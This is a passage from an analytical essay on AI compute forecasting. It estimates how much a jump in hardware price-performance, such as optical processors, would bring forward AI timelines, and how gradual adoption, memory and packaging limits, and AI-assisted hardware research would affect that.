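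The tournament is weak evidence against optical computing. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions, and one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the median forecasts for 2024 were too pessimistic about hardware prices and spending. Cotra's forecast of hardware prices was closer, but she considered it one of the least reliable parts of her report, especially for the years after 2040.

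In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) estimated about a 20% chance that price-performance would start to grow robustly faster within 20 years and keep up the new pace for another 30. He found it hard to imagine that engineers would suddenly discover a much faster-improving kind of hardware after a decade of slower progress. The 20% also covers faster improvement in ordinary chips, so it isn't the probability of an optical or quantum jump. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is already more than twice Barnett's baseline growth rate, although differences in method may explain part of the gap.

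Barnett mainly objected that Cotra used single numbers for hardware, algorithms and spending, which made her forecast look more certain than it was. This is a good argument for including a possible jump as a small probability. If an immediate tenfold fall in price would bring the forecast date forward by 1.4 years, a 10% chance of one would bring the average date forward by less than two months. But it would raise the chance of a very early date by more than this average suggests.

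Progress in ordinary chips may also slow. A reader of Barnett's post pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by around 2080. Chipmakers would have to slow down long before then, unless they found a cheaper way to make chips. If progress did slow, any later jump from a new technology would equal more years of ordinary progress.

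### What recent forecasts assume

The most detailed supply forecast of 2025 is Dean's *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. He took the 1.35 from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's product plans. He expected the cost of owning and running the equivalent of one H100 to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, which is also about 35% more computation per dollar each year. Neither factor allows for a new kind of processor, which is reasonable for such a short forecast.

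Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) looked further ahead in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and combined this with OpenAI's own spending projections to predict models' time horizons. A model's time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR, is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it completes half the time.

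In their model, almost all progress comes from compute. More training compute directly makes AI systems more capable, and more compute for experiments leads to better algorithms. If both grow steadily, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so ten times as much compute would eventually make the time horizon about ten times as long. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a tenfold increase would equal about 23 months of progress. If compute were growing at half its earlier rate, the same increase would equal nearly four years of progress.

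The evidence for this relation is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of language models. Within each family, the algorithms stayed the same and only training compute varied. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each model family and benchmark, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The approach also assumes that AI systems cannot produce rapid progress by improving algorithms without more compute. If they can, hardware would matter less than the approach implies.

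Epoch AI's projections also follow existing hardware trends. It forecasts that about 10 models will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Both scenarios assume the same hardware price-performance, and uncertainty about it only widens the range around each number.

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* criticises this reliance on a single trend. When GPUs were the only important AI hardware, forecasters could reasonably extrapolate from one trend. Now several designs are developing side by side, including chips that keep all their data in fast on-chip memory and chips the size of a silicon wafer. Each design has its own bottleneck, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, for instance, may hold back GPUs but not chips that don't use it. Optical processors would add another trend to track.

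### How much time a jump would save

The time saved is the logarithm of the jump divided by the logarithm of annual growth, as it was for price-performance. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold jump saves ln(10) / ln(5), or about 1.4 years, compared with 5.8 years for price-performance. The saving is smaller because rising budgets also increase training compute, so developers would soon reach the same level without the new hardware.

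| What is growing | Growth per year | Twofold jump | Tenfold jump | 54-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute (Epoch AI) | 5-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Leading AI company's compute until 2027 (Dean) | 3.4-fold | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| World stock of AI compute until 2027 (Dean) | 2.25-fold | 10 months | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Frontier training compute if spending stops rising | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 11.9 years |

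The last row comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, which puts recent growth in the compute of frontier training systems at 3.55-fold a year. Once budgets stop growing, compute would grow only through better price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year. A tenfold jump in price-performance would then equal almost seven years of growth. The effect of a jump therefore depends on its timing as well as its size, and optical processors that arrived in the 2030s might change forecasts more than the same processors would today.

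The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are in the data. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered the estimate of recent growth to 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold jump would equal 1.9 years of growth.

A hardware jump would bring forward a capability forecast by less time than a compute forecast, because algorithms are improving too. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability 2.8-fold a year, fivefold annual growth in compute becomes 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. A tenfold jump then equals only about ten months of growth.

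These figures apply only if the whole cost of training falls tenfold. Based on Cottier and colleagues' cost breakdown, an accelerator that was ten times cheaper and used a tenth of the electricity would make a training run only about 1.9 times cheaper. That saving equals less than five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

### Why a jump would reach the market gradually

Developers can't move all their spending to a new processor at once. Suppose they spend a share *s* of their budget on hardware that does *g* times as much computation per dollar, and the rest on ordinary chips. The same budget then buys

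(1 − *s*) + *s* × *g*

times as much computation as before.

| Share of spending on new hardware | Compute if it is 10 times cheaper | Time saved at fivefold growth | Compute if it is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 3 weeks | 1.99 times |
| 5% | 1.45 times | 3 months | 5.95 times |
| 25% | 3.25 times | 9 months | 25.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 17 months | 100 times |

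Suppose the new hardware's share rose from nothing to 1%, 5%, 25%, 75% and 100% in successive years, while both kinds of hardware kept improving by 49% a year. In the fastest year, computation per dollar would grow about 3.6-fold, which equals 3.2 years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' method subtracts the one year of progress expected anyway, so the jump would be only 2.2 years. Gradual adoption would spread the tenfold laboratory improvement over several years in the market.

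Existing hardware would make the increase in compute even more gradual. Dean's forecast has the world's stock of compute growing 2.25-fold in a year, which means adding 1.25 units for every unit already installed. If all new hardware suddenly became ten times cheaper and buyers spent the same amount, they would add 12.5 units instead. The total stock at the end of the year would then be six times as large as forecast, rather than ten times.

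Owners would also have little reason to scrap GPUs they have already paid for. Energy is only about 9% of the cost of a training run, so buying and running a system that was ten times cheaper would cost about as much as powering the GPUs they already own. They would replace working GPUs mainly where they were short of power or space.

Factory capacity limits how fast a new processor's share of AI chip spending could grow. Dean reports that TSMC expanded its advanced packaging, the process that joins processors to their memory, about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. Epoch AI's figures imply that total spending on AI chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. If the new processor's sales also grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would rise from 1% to 25% in eight years. At fivefold growth, which is easier for a small producer than for a large one, that would take three years.

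Memory could be a tighter limit. Dean expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow 1.65-fold a year, after allowing for the increasing difficulty of making it. An optical processor that needed as much of this memory as a GPU does could not make total compute grow faster than that. Prices could still fall if the threat of competition made GPU makers accept lower margins.

Software would add another delay. A developer would first have to adapt its training code and check that a large model trained on the new hardware was as good as one trained on GPUs. A mistake could waste months of work, so the first orders would probably be small.

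Large AI companies also commit to hardware well in advance. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and planned to have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Developers design the power supply, cooling and racks of these sites around particular chips. Sites already under construction might therefore not use a new processor, even if it was clearly better.

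A single company could still see something close to a jump. If 5% of the world's compute spending went to hardware that was ten times cheaper, that hardware would provide about a third of all the compute bought that year. A developer that secured the entire supply could train a much larger model than its rivals, although average compute per dollar worldwide would have risen by only 45%. Forecasts of the most capable model therefore depend on both who gets the first processors and how many there are.

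### What could make the change faster

Buyers would switch sooner if their existing training code ran unchanged and gave the same results. Nvidia's Blackwell chips came close to this because they used the same software as earlier GPUs, and they also had the same main suppliers. Even so, the switch took about a year, and a new type of processor probably couldn't spread much faster. Analog optical processors would take longer because existing code couldn't run on them unchanged.

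Spare capacity in existing chip factories could also speed up production. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and expected them to need no more than about 40% by 2027. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks, so production of a processor that needed little of either could have grown quickly without new factories. Optical processors are only partly suited to this. Some can be made on older production lines, but they still need complex packaging and electronic memory.

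AI systems that speed up hardware research are the hardest of these possibilities to assess. One team in the forecasting tournament thought advanced AI could cut hardware prices dramatically and unpredictably. Dean expected a much smaller effect by 2027. He forecast that the average AI chip made that year would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 with automated research, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. The difference equals about three and a half months of progress at his rate. He expected companies to use most of their automated research for other purposes, and hardware improvements to keep getting harder.

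AI can speed up design and simulation more easily than manufacturing. Suppose a new processor takes six years to go from a demonstration to its first large installation, and half of that time is design work. If AI made design ten times faster, the total would fall to 3.3 years. Engineers would still have to make test chips, find out why some failed, and equip production lines. Better simulations might save more time by reducing the number of failed attempts.

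Forecasting models differ in whether they include AI's effect on hardware research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, in which AI gradually takes over both software and hardware research. The AI Futures model covers only software research. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, adjusted his own forecast for what the model leaves out, raising the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He did so partly because AI might speed up hardware research and production. He noted that these take longer to respond than software, but thought a year might be enough for a substantial effect.

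Lifland made this adjustment for the period after AI systems can do all of a company's coding. If it takes systems that advanced to greatly speed up hardware research, the resulting processors would come too late to make automated coding arrive sooner. They could still shorten the time from automated coding to superintelligence, particularly if a lack of compute slowed software progress.
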